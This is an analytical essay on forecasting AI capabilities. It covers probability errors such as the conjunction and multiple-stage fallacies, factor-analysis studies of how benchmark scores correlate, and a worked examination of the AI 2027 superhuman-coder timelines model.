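Critics of these experiments, notably the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argued that many of the errors come from asking about probabilities and largely disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead. Tversky and Kahneman's own results show how much the format matters. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one.

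| Version of the question | Students who rated the combination higher |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating how many were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The error was harder to correct in the Linda problem. When students chose which description of Linda to bet on, 56% still picked "bank teller and feminist" over "bank teller". When the simpler option said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% still rated the combination as more likely. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

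Asking people for counts instead of probabilities doesn't always prevent these errors either. One group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and another estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins concludes that the two sides largely agree about the effects of asking for frequencies. They disagree more deeply about whether a single event has a probability, which Gigerenzer denies. Anyone who estimates the probability that five skills will arrive by 2030 has to side with Kahneman and Tversky on that point.

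Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) raise a different objection in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*. They examined 604 experiments on judgement and found that research after 1974, including 43 experiments on the conjunction problem, relied mostly on written scenarios, with little practice or feedback. People can do much better when they learn the odds by watching examples. In one study of how people revise probabilities after new evidence, 18% of answers were correct when participants read a description and 79% when they learned from experience. Problems about combined events showed the same pattern.

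This is a good reason not to treat the Linda results as a measure of everyday competence. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't show how common such errors normally are. But long-range AI forecasting resembles the written scenarios more than the experiments that let people learn. A forecast for 2030 resolves once, years later, and by then the technology and the questions have changed. The format is easier to improve than the lack of feedback, since a forecaster can picture 100 futures and count how many contain all five skills.

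### Narrow ranges and conflicting dates for AI

In late 2024, Carlini asked his readers to give 90% intervals for their answers to 30 questions. One was what percentage of participants the best available AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Anyone could have answered 0% to 100% and been certain of being right, but the readers' ranges were so narrow and so spread out that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

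Overconfidence usually shows only after the outcomes are known, but Carlini could see it in advance on this question. If his readers were well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges would contain the answer, averaged over many questions. A surprise could make nearly everyone miss on a single question, but here even the most favourable outcome would leave half of them wrong. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who dismissed the technology. His readers volunteered and had nothing at stake, so professional forecasters may do better.

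Each of these ranges covers a single capability, and combining them makes the overconfidence worse. Someone with five independent 90% ranges expects all five to contain the outcomes 59% of the time. If each range has only a 50% chance of containing its outcome, all five will do so 3% of the time. Dependence between the outcomes could raise that probability, but never above 50%.

Surveys of AI researchers show a different kind of inconsistency. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their combined forecasts for two related milestones: when machines working without human help could outperform humans at every possible task, and when every occupation would be fully automatable.

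| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

A machine that outperforms humans at every possible task can also do the tasks that make up every occupation. The ability to automate every occupation should therefore arrive no later than such a machine, and its probability by 2047, the researchers' median date for the machine, should be at least 50%. The researchers instead put the median for automating every occupation 69 years later. In the 2022 survey the gap was larger, at 104 years, with medians of 2060 and 2164.

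The wording may explain part of this, since "fully automatable" could make people think of obstacles that "outperform" doesn't. It is harder to say which forecast is further from the truth. "Every possible task" may be so abstract that people rely on their general impression of AI progress and forget how many tasks AI has to master. "Every occupation" may make them think of difficult cases, such as surgeons and plumbers, and treat each as a separate obstacle. If so, the first forecast is too early and the second is too late. The survey can't show this, but forecasters also make the second mistake in writing.

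### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, which Trump went on to win. According to Arbital's online reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiplied together come to about 1.6%.

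A single surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast. Arbital criticizes the probabilities that Silver's numbers implied for the later stages. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two. Prediction markets put that chance at 75%. Replacing 25% with 75% in the original calculation triples the forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%, which still makes Trump's success unlikely. Any larger correction would have to come from the first four stages, and the March market price doesn't show whether Silver's probabilities for those were too low.

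One of the three errors that Arbital and other critics identify in this style of forecast is failing to condition on the earlier successes. For example, a Trump who had won the early votes was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed. Arbital suggests that even people who know to do this don't do it enough. They change their minds a lot when they see a surprising success, but much less when they only imagine one.

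Forecasters also avoid probabilities near 100%. This is a particular danger for people who have read about overconfidence and learned to distrust anyone who claims to be 95% sure. If an outcome with a 50% chance is split into ten equally likely steps, each step must have a probability of about 93%. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 80% can give the outcome at most 11%, or about 1% if there are twenty steps. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into more steps.

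Small errors compound because they tend to be in the same direction. If each of ten probabilities is 10% too low (say, 81% instead of 90%), their product is only 35% of what it should be. If the probabilities are equally often too high and too low, most of the errors cancel, and the product is typically wrong by only about a third. Reluctance to state high probabilities makes every estimate too low, so these errors don't cancel.

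A list of stages can leave out other routes to the same result. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so the sixth stage never took place. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning enough delegates outright and, if he falls short, a 50% chance of winning the fight at the convention. He then has a 75% chance of the nomination, which matches the market's 75% only by coincidence. Treating both wins as necessary gives 25%, a third of the correct figure.

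The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the correct result for any number of stages, provided each probability is truly conditional on the earlier stages and every stage is truly necessary. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, nevertheless considers the whole method doomed and recommends that nobody use it. In the example of five AI skills with a score correlation of 0.5, errors come only from the inputs. The right conditional probabilities give 51%, while a forecaster who caps them at 85% gets 42%, and one who uses 80% throughout gets 33%.

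That reply is correct, but it doesn't address the claim that the probabilities people assign to each stage are usually too low, for which the evidence is thin. Trump's nomination became the standard example because it was a surprise, while nobody retells the cases where a long list of stages ended in failure as predicted. Conditioning on earlier successes can also lower a stage's probability, which matters in the most elaborate example from AI forecasting.

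### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Its judges put the chance of this by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 0.4%, based on their estimates of the probability of ten events, each given the ones before it.

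| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier events | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots are available at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
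| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest figure, 16%, combines two estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI will probably need about as much computing power as a human brain, but their 80% interval extends four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) either way. They also estimate that computer hardware in 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by at most about two. AGI would then be cheap enough only if it needed a thousandth of the brain's computing power or less. A bell curve with their 80% interval puts the chance of that at 17%, close to their figure.

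They anticipate the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy, and concede that any framework with ten factors is almost bound to give a low answer. But they say their steps are generic enough to cover many different routes, and the only route they rule out on principle is AGI that runs on something other than transistors made in expensive factories. They also say their probabilities are conditional, so they expect companies in a world on course for AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster. But they think earlier successes would make some later steps harder, because governments would regulate more and war would become more likely, as a country that sees a rival about to gain AGI may lash out.

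That answers the crude version of the criticism, but critics can still dispute whether the estimates fully account for how earlier steps affect later ones. Algorithms good enough to pass the first two steps might also need less computing power, which would make the third step more likely. Derailment also depends on timing, since a war in 2040 can't prevent something that companies finished in 2035. Some steps may also be unnecessary to meet the contest's definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take it to require that AGI is already in use on a large scale, so they include robots and a massive expansion of chip production. Someone who thinks the definition is about what AI could do if deployed would drop both.

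The effect of each change on their answer is easy to calculate.

| Change to the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| AGI probably needs 100 times less computing power than they assume (16% becomes 37%) | 0.9% |
| Nothing derails progress | 1.1% |
| Robots and massive chip production are unnecessary | 1.4% |
| All three changes together | 9% |

None of these changes alone brings the joint probability close to the judges' range of 10% to 45%, and all three together leave it just below the lower end. So the dispute is about more than one bad number. To reach the judges' range, the ten factors would need a geometric mean between 79% and 92%, but in the published table it is 58%. If critics could show that all ten figures were unconditional, the joint probability could be anything from zero to 16%, because its only upper limit would be the probability of the least likely step.

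The low estimate may turn out to be right, but "less than 1%" is harder to defend than "unlikely". If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their critics a 10% chance of being right about all three changes, their forecast would be a weighted average of 9% and 0.4%, or about 1.3%. Small probabilities are very sensitive to the chance that the model behind them is wrong, and a table of ten best estimates leaves that chance out.

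### Too many routes

People sometimes argue that an event is likely because it could happen in many ways. For example, there may be ten approaches to giving AI systems a reliable long-term memory, each with a 10% chance of working by 2030. Adding these chances gives 100%, which is correct only if no two approaches can both work. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. If all ten depend on the same missing idea, it could be as low as 10%.

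Overestimating the chance of each approach distorts the total as much as underestimating the chance of each stage does when every stage must succeed. If ten independent approaches each have a 5% chance of working, rather than 10%, the chance that at least one works is 40%, not 65%. Forecasters seldom write out this calculation. More often they say that there are many ways for something to happen and leave the audience to infer that it is likely.

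Bar-Hillel's participants made the opposite mistake when they underestimated the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries. People who estimate by intuition tend to stay close to the probability of a single route, while people who list the routes can easily count the same possibility several times. Positive correlation makes complete success and complete failure both more likely, so someone who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate the chance that every step succeeds and overestimate the chance that at least one route does.

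### Telling which error a forecast contains

How a forecaster arrived at a number is the best clue to what is wrong with it.

| Method | Likely error | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a whole scenario by feel | Too high | Is it more likely than its least likely part? |
| Multiplying many steps | Too low | Would the last factor still seem right if all the other steps had succeeded? |
| Judging "at least one of these" by feel | Too low | Is it less likely than the best single route? |
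| Adding up many routes | Too high | Could one obstacle block several of them? |

A short calculation helps when the method is unknown. For k skills with the same single probability p and a joint forecast J, the average chance of each later skill, given the earlier ones, is

(J / p)^(1/(k − 1))

If a forecaster gives each of five skills an 80% chance of arriving, a joint forecast of 72% implies a 97% chance that each later skill will arrive once the ones before it have. A joint forecast of 33% implies that this chance stays at 80%, so the forecaster would be no more confident of the fifth skill after the other four had arrived. Most people can say which of these is closer to what they believe. Someone who would give planning about an 86% chance once coding has arrived, and the fifth skill about a 92% chance once the other four have, should find 72% too high and 33% too low.

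## How closely AI capabilities rise together

Forecasters can start with benchmark scores to estimate how much likelier one AI skill becomes once others have arrived. Systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared systems' rankings on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high for pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, as for pairs from the same field. However, forecasters can't use these correlations directly in a joint forecast, because two scores can rise together for years while forecasters' errors about them remain unrelated.

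### From a table of scores to a common factor

Researchers start with a table with a row for each AI system and a column for each benchmark. If every column ranks the systems in much the same order, one number per system can summarize most of the table. Factor analysis estimates unobserved quantities that would explain the correlations between columns. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between systems.

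If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With twelve benchmarks, the first component explains 8% of the variation if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, 54% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 81% if every pair has a correlation of 0.79. So a first component that explains "over half the variation" may reflect only moderate correlations.

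*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every system in the same way. In July 2026 the leaderboard had 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, each entry being one system at one reasoning setting. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variation, as much as 9.5 typical benchmarks, compared with at most about 1.8 in nearly all random tables of the same size. The second component accounted for as much as 0.9 typical benchmarks, less than the 1.6 that chance could easily produce, so by this test the table has one common factor.

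### One number for each system

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed a single factor from the start and used it to compare systems that had never taken the same tests. They had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the table empty. They gave each system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then searched for the values that best reproduced the known scores under the rule

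score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the same kind of curve for single exam questions. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the curve's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The capability of the leading systems grew by about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the best score on a benchmark with a slope of 4 rises from 10% to 50% in one year and to 90% in the next.

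Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and in September 2026 it listed GPT-6 Astra at 167.

If the rule were exact, anyone who underestimated C for 2030 would underestimate scores on every benchmark. The rule works fairly well. On average, it accounts for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. The scale also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

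The rule is less accurate where developers have specialised. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the rule predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini systems scored higher than predicted and several Claude systems scored lower.

The distances between scores on such a scale are less reliable than the order of the systems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested a similar scale by removing six benchmarks whose answers might have leaked into training data. The ranking of systems hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But in two of the three versions of the calculation,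 removing the benchmarks roughly halved the estimated contribution of rising capability to the fall in AI prices. A forecaster who extends a line on the ECI to 2030 relies on the distances, so agreement about the order of today's systems gives the forecast little support.

### What one number misses

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the single-factor assumption against alternatives. They compared six possible structures, using the answers of more than 4,000 openly available systems to individual questions from six benchmarks. Four of the structures show the main result. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

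| Structure | Misfit to the correlations | Average error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| A general factor, plus an unrelated remainder for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| A general factor, plus remainders that may be related | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Unrelated factors fit the correlations worst, since they imply that skill on one benchmark says nothing about skill on another. They still predict held-out data well, probably because a system's other answers on the same benchmark are enough for that. The most flexible structure fits the correlations best but predicts badly, a sign that it has fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues therefore prefer the general factor with unrelated remainders, which they call a bifactor model:

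answer = a × general factor + b × benchmark's own factor + noise

The general factor rose steadily with the size of a system, while most of the factors specific to single benchmarks hardly did. After accounting for general ability, performance on some benchmarks moved in opposite directions. Systems set up to follow instructions in a chat format did much better on the instruction-following benchmark than their general ability would suggest, and worse on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. The estimated loss on MuSR was much less stable than the gain in following instructions, and many entries on this leaderboard are variants of a few base systems. Still, this is a plausible example of skills that trade off against each other at a given level of general ability.

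In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) measured the remainders more practically, as errors in predicting hidden scores. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 systems on 133 benchmarks, 23% of the possible total. They then hid half of each system's scores and predicted them from the other half and from the other systems' scores. Predictions using two factors had the smallest errors, and the typical prediction missed by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale.

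| Stated coverage | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 80% | 19.6 points |
| 90% | 27.0 points |
| 95% | 35.4 points |

A prediction of 60% therefore has an 80% interval from about 50% to 70%. If the errors followed a single bell curve with the same typical error, the 95% interval would be only about 27 points wide. Big misses are more common than that, so someone who read "within 4.6 points" as a normal margin of error would be overconfident.

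The width of the intervals also depends on how many other systems have scores on the target benchmark. The median 80% interval was 32 points wide with five such scores and 23 points wide with twenty. Forecasters tend to care most about new benchmarks, which have few scores and therefore wider intervals.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 systems, using only data from before each system's release and one or more of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score from the new system and 4.8 with five. The second figure somewhat understates the error because they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error.

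Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid or practical work need a factor of their own. Four of the twelve benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard measure such work, including GDPval, the set of tasks from 44 occupations. The four formed no separate factor under the test Zhu had chosen in advance. Zhu then predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. An average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the four practical benchmarks, and three factors accounted for 81%.

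That improvement cuts the typical error by about 9%. Three factors also predicted the eight academic and technical benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information isn't specific to practical work. The three factors did better only with linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate here. The average did better with methods based on decision trees. Zhu also left the other practical benchmarks in the table while predicting each one, so the result doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict practical work.

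### Why the studies count different numbers of factors

| Study | Data | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 179 systems, 38 benchmarks, mostly empty table | One, by assumption |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 open systems, 6 benchmarks, single questions | One general factor and six smaller ones |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 systems, 133 benchmarks, 23% full | Two |
| Zhu | 96 entries, 12 benchmarks, complete | One by a formal test, but three predict slightly better |

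These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different tests and data. A second factor passes a formal test only if it stands out clearly from chance, which is hard with 96 entries, but a factor too weak to pass can still improve predictions a little. Hardy and colleagues analyzed individual benchmark questions, where features peculiar to one benchmark show up repeatedly, while the other studies used only each benchmark's overall score.

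How closely capabilities appear to rise together also depends on which systems and benchmarks are included. When systems range from very weak to very strong, almost any two tests will rank most of them similarly. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained only about half the variation, compared with 79% in Zhu's table. Epoch AI's analysis used only benchmarks from 2023 or later and estimated missing scores from similar systems, and either choice could change the share.

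Small samples can make the first components look stronger than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two components explain over 90% of the variation in every complete block of their table, but the block with thirteen benchmarks contains only six systems. Six systems can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two components were likely to explain a lot of the variation. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval and a web-search benchmark across only five systems, and warn against drawing any conclusion from it.

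All four studies are compatible with one dominant factor, but none shows why it exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers pay for work on all the abilities at once. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

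In the deep world, a skill that developers have neglected, such as long-term memory, should improve as the others do. In the contingent world, it will stay behind until someone invests in it, and a forecaster who relies on past correlations between heavily funded skills will be too confident that it will keep up. Epoch AI considers Claude's strength in coding and relative weakness in advanced mathematics to be slight evidence for the contingent world.

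### Strong correlation with unrelated surprises

Suppose a developer releases eight systems at equal intervals and tests each on two benchmarks, A and B. Both scores rise by an average of 8 points per release. Each score is 5 points above or below its trend, and the deviations on A are unrelated to those on B.

| Release | Score on A | Score on B | Surprise on A | Surprise on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
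| 1 | 25 | 15 | +5 | +5 |
| 2 | 33 | 13 | +5 | −5 |
| 3 | 31 | 21 | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | 39 | 39 | −5 | +5 |
| 5 | 47 | 47 | −5 | +5 |
| 6 | 55 | 45 | −5 | −5 |
| 7 | 73 | 53 | +5 | −5 |
| 8 | 81 | 71 | +5 | +5 |

Scores on tests A and B have a correlation of 0.93, entirely because later systems beat earlier ones on both tests. The scores' deviations from the trend have a correlation of exactly zero, so someone who already knew the trend would learn nothing about B from a good result on A.

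If T is the variance due to the trend, S is the variance of the surprises and r is the correlation between the surprises, the correlation between the scores is

(T + rS) / (T + S)

Here T is 336 and S is 25. The correlation between the scores would be 0.86 if the surprises were perfectly opposed and 1 if they were identical. The scores would therefore be highly correlated however the surprises were related, so a high correlation between scores is almost no evidence about that relationship.

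Using the wrong correlation can change a forecast a lot. For the five skills with an 80% chance each, the chance that all five arrive is 33% under independence and 69% in the one-factor model with a score correlation of about 0.9. If a forecaster's errors about the five skills are unrelated, taking the correlation from a leaderboard would more than double the joint probability.

Epoch AI points out the same problem in its own figures. METR's time horizons cover systems from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and systems that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The Fiction.liveBench scores only cover systems released since December 2024, so their ranking can more easily differ from rankings on other tests.

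Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. After the subtraction, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. When Zhu kept only one entry per system, the drop was 24 points.

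So a large common factor remains, unlike in the example with A and B. But much of it may come from comparing expensive systems with cheap ones released in the same month, or the same system at high and low reasoning settings. A forecast of the best score in 2030 is about the strongest systems rather than typical ones, so including small, cheap systems that are weak at everything does little to help predict whether record scores in coding and planning will beat expectations together.

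### When the forecast gets the pace wrong

Subtracting a known trend can also make forecast errors look less related than they will be, because a forecaster doesn't know the future trend. Suppose someone extends both lines in the example by 8 points per release, but both scores then rise by 16 per release. Four releases later, both forecasts are 32 points too low, give or take the usual 5-point surprises.

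Uncertainty about the pace matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Suppose the forecaster's error about the shared pace has a standard deviation of 3 points per release, and each benchmark still has its own surprises of 5 points. For a forecast h releases ahead, the correlation between the two errors is

9h² / (9h² + 25)

The resulting correlation is 0.26 for the next release, 0.59 for two releases ahead and 0.85 for four. If half of the variance in the pace is specific to each benchmark, the correlation for four releases ahead is only 0.43. The right correlation for a joint forecast therefore depends on how far ahead the forecast is and how much of the uncertainty about the pace is shared across benchmarks.

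The ECI's history gives some evidence that the pace of progress can change on many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues found that the leading systems' capability grew by 0.35 units a year before about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. They also found that a forecaster who extended the existing trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Because the ECI combines many benchmarks, such an underestimate means that scores on many of them were higher than expected.

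This is one episode, and the method for finding such changes isn't very reliable. It detected a change 38% of the time in simulated data with a steady pace. Ho and colleagues extended the overall trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this a naive forecast because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. Either slower growth in computing power or AI systems that speed up AI research would move the time horizon and most benchmark scores together.

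Measuring how closely forecast errors move together requires a record of several forecasts and their outcomes; leaderboards alone are not enough. Such a record exists for the five benchmarks in Epoch AI's review of 2025.

### The best score in each column

Forecasters often track the highest score on each benchmark, regardless of which system achieved it. Together, these scores describe an imaginary system that combines the strengths of several real ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that, apart from general ability, the main difference between systems was that some were relatively good at coding and long documents, and others at web search and competition mathematics. In their data from May 2026, GPT-5.4 was among the five strongest systems overall and among the five that leaned most towards search and mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older system, leaned strongly towards coding and long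 documents.

The gap between the record scores on each test and the scores of the best single system can matter a lot when a forecast requires one system to have every skill. Suppose three systems each have a 50% chance of passing each of five tests, and all the results are independent. The chance that every test has at least one system that passes it is 51%, but the chance that at least one system passes all five is only 9%. If each system instead had a 50% chance of passing all five tests and otherwise passed none, both chances would be 87.5%. A strong general factor narrows the gap, but variation that the factor doesn't explain keeps it from closing.

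Part of a record score is also luck. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same test again can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that a different testing setup can change it by more than 5. If three equally capable systems had unrelated errors the size of those in their study, the highest score on each benchmark would average about 6 points above the systems' true level. Hardy and colleagues found something similar when they ranked the systems on whole leaderboards by the general factor alone. Only one system from the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%.

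Each score on an overall index describes a single system, so it doesn't mix results from several, but different indexes can have different leaders. GPT-6 Astra set the record on the ECI in September 2026. By the end of that month, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index with 58, according to the company's page on Opus 5.5, while GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier in the month. Opus 5.5 came out only on 22 September, so the difference in leaders may partly reflect which systems each organisation had tested by then.

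Sometimes one system leads on almost every benchmark. According to Epoch AI, Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 showed it ahead on nineteen benchmarks, so the best scores on those tests briefly all came from one system. A forecaster can check for this by finding the system with the best result on the hardest requirement and looking at its results on the others.

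## A worked case: the AI 2027 forecast for superhuman coders

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic worked with professional forecasters from FutureSearch on this joint forecast, which states every component, the range for each and the correlation between them.

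AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task in AI research that an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. One system therefore has to meet requirements for skill, speed and efficiency together, though it doesn't have to choose which experiments are worth running. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no major supply disruption and no deliberate slowdown.

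Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The simpler one extends METR's trend in time horizons until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated that the required horizon was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. The interval is this wide because a single number had to cover every difference between METR's tidy test tasks and real work. He gave more weight to the second model, called benchmarks-and-gaps, which lists those differences and estimates each one.

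### The seven gaps

The second model starts when AI systems master RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic define mastery as a score of 1.5, roughly what they think the best human could average with eight hours per task. The median human score after eight hours was 0.66, and the best AI system scored about 0.6. The model then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that point and a superhuman coder. The table gives medians in months, with 80% intervals in brackets.

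| Gap | What the system must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long software projects, given clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Work across files with 500,000 lines of code or more | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
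| Parallel projects | Handle several projects whose code interacts | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Meet the price and speed in the definition | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

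These are months of progress at the 2024 rate, so they can take less calendar time if research speeds up.

Only the estimate for the first gap is based mostly on a trend. Lifland expected a system that had just mastered RE-Bench to have an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours, and he expected the first milestone to require about 90 hours. That increase takes about five doublings, or 15 months at his median of 3 months per doubling, which is close to the 18 months that the simulation produced.

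The estimate for feedback loops shows how much judgement the others involved. Many AI systems score well on RE-Bench by making several attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one. Lifland guessed that losing access to these scores would set a system back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because truly vague tasks are much harder still, and then by 10% to 50%, because a system that can already finish huge projects must have learned to cope with poor feedback. He asked an AI model, o3-mini, to combine the three ranges, got roughly 0.8 to 45 months, and kept that result because it seemed about right. If the three ranges are 80% intervals for independent lognormal quantities, their product has a median of about 4 months and an 80% interval of 0.7 to 27 months, somewhat below the figures he used.

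FutureSearch expected most of the gaps to take longer to close, and the largest disagreement was about feedback loops. Dan Schwarz, one of its forecasters, argued that if a software task takes people six months, developers may need about that long to produce training examples or check results. Lifland relied on Epoch AI data in which the price of a given level of performance fell about 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected it to fall about 10-fold. Schwarz also thought very large codebases might require new training methods, in which case a trend from smaller ones would be a poor guide.

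### Why the gaps add up

Each milestone includes the requirements of all earlier ones. For example, the feedback milestone requires the same month-long projects in the same huge codebases, but without tests. A system can't pass a later milestone before an earlier one, so the total time is the sum of the gaps between milestones rather than the longest gap.

This design also makes the estimates conditional. The gap for feedback loops is the extra time needed by a system that has already passed the first two milestones, so Lifland cut it to between 10% and 50% of its full size to avoid counting some of the same progress twice.

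The model represents each gap except the first as a lognormal distribution fitted to its 80% interval. It draws the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, using the same kind of bell-curve scores as the one-factor model described earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic assume a positive correlation because the difficulties of the different capabilities are probably related, but they give no evidence for 0.7 in particular.

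The last six of Lifland's gaps show how much the setting matters. Their medians add up to 24.5 months, but their means add up to about 68 because the distributions are skewed. The figures below for correlations of 0 and 0.7 are approximate.

| Correlation between the six gaps | Median total | 80% interval | Chance of 12 months or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 months | 15 to 140 months | 4% |
| 0.7 | 30 months | 6 to 150 months | 22% |
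| 1 | 24.5 months | 4 to 151 months | 30% |

Changing the gaps from independent to correlated at 0.7 shortens the median by about ten months and makes a very quick crossing about five times as likely, but it hardly changes the upper end. The intervals are so lopsided that one very slow gap is enough to make the total long, even if the others aren't slow. A quick total requires all six gaps to be short, which rarely happens unless their lengths are correlated.

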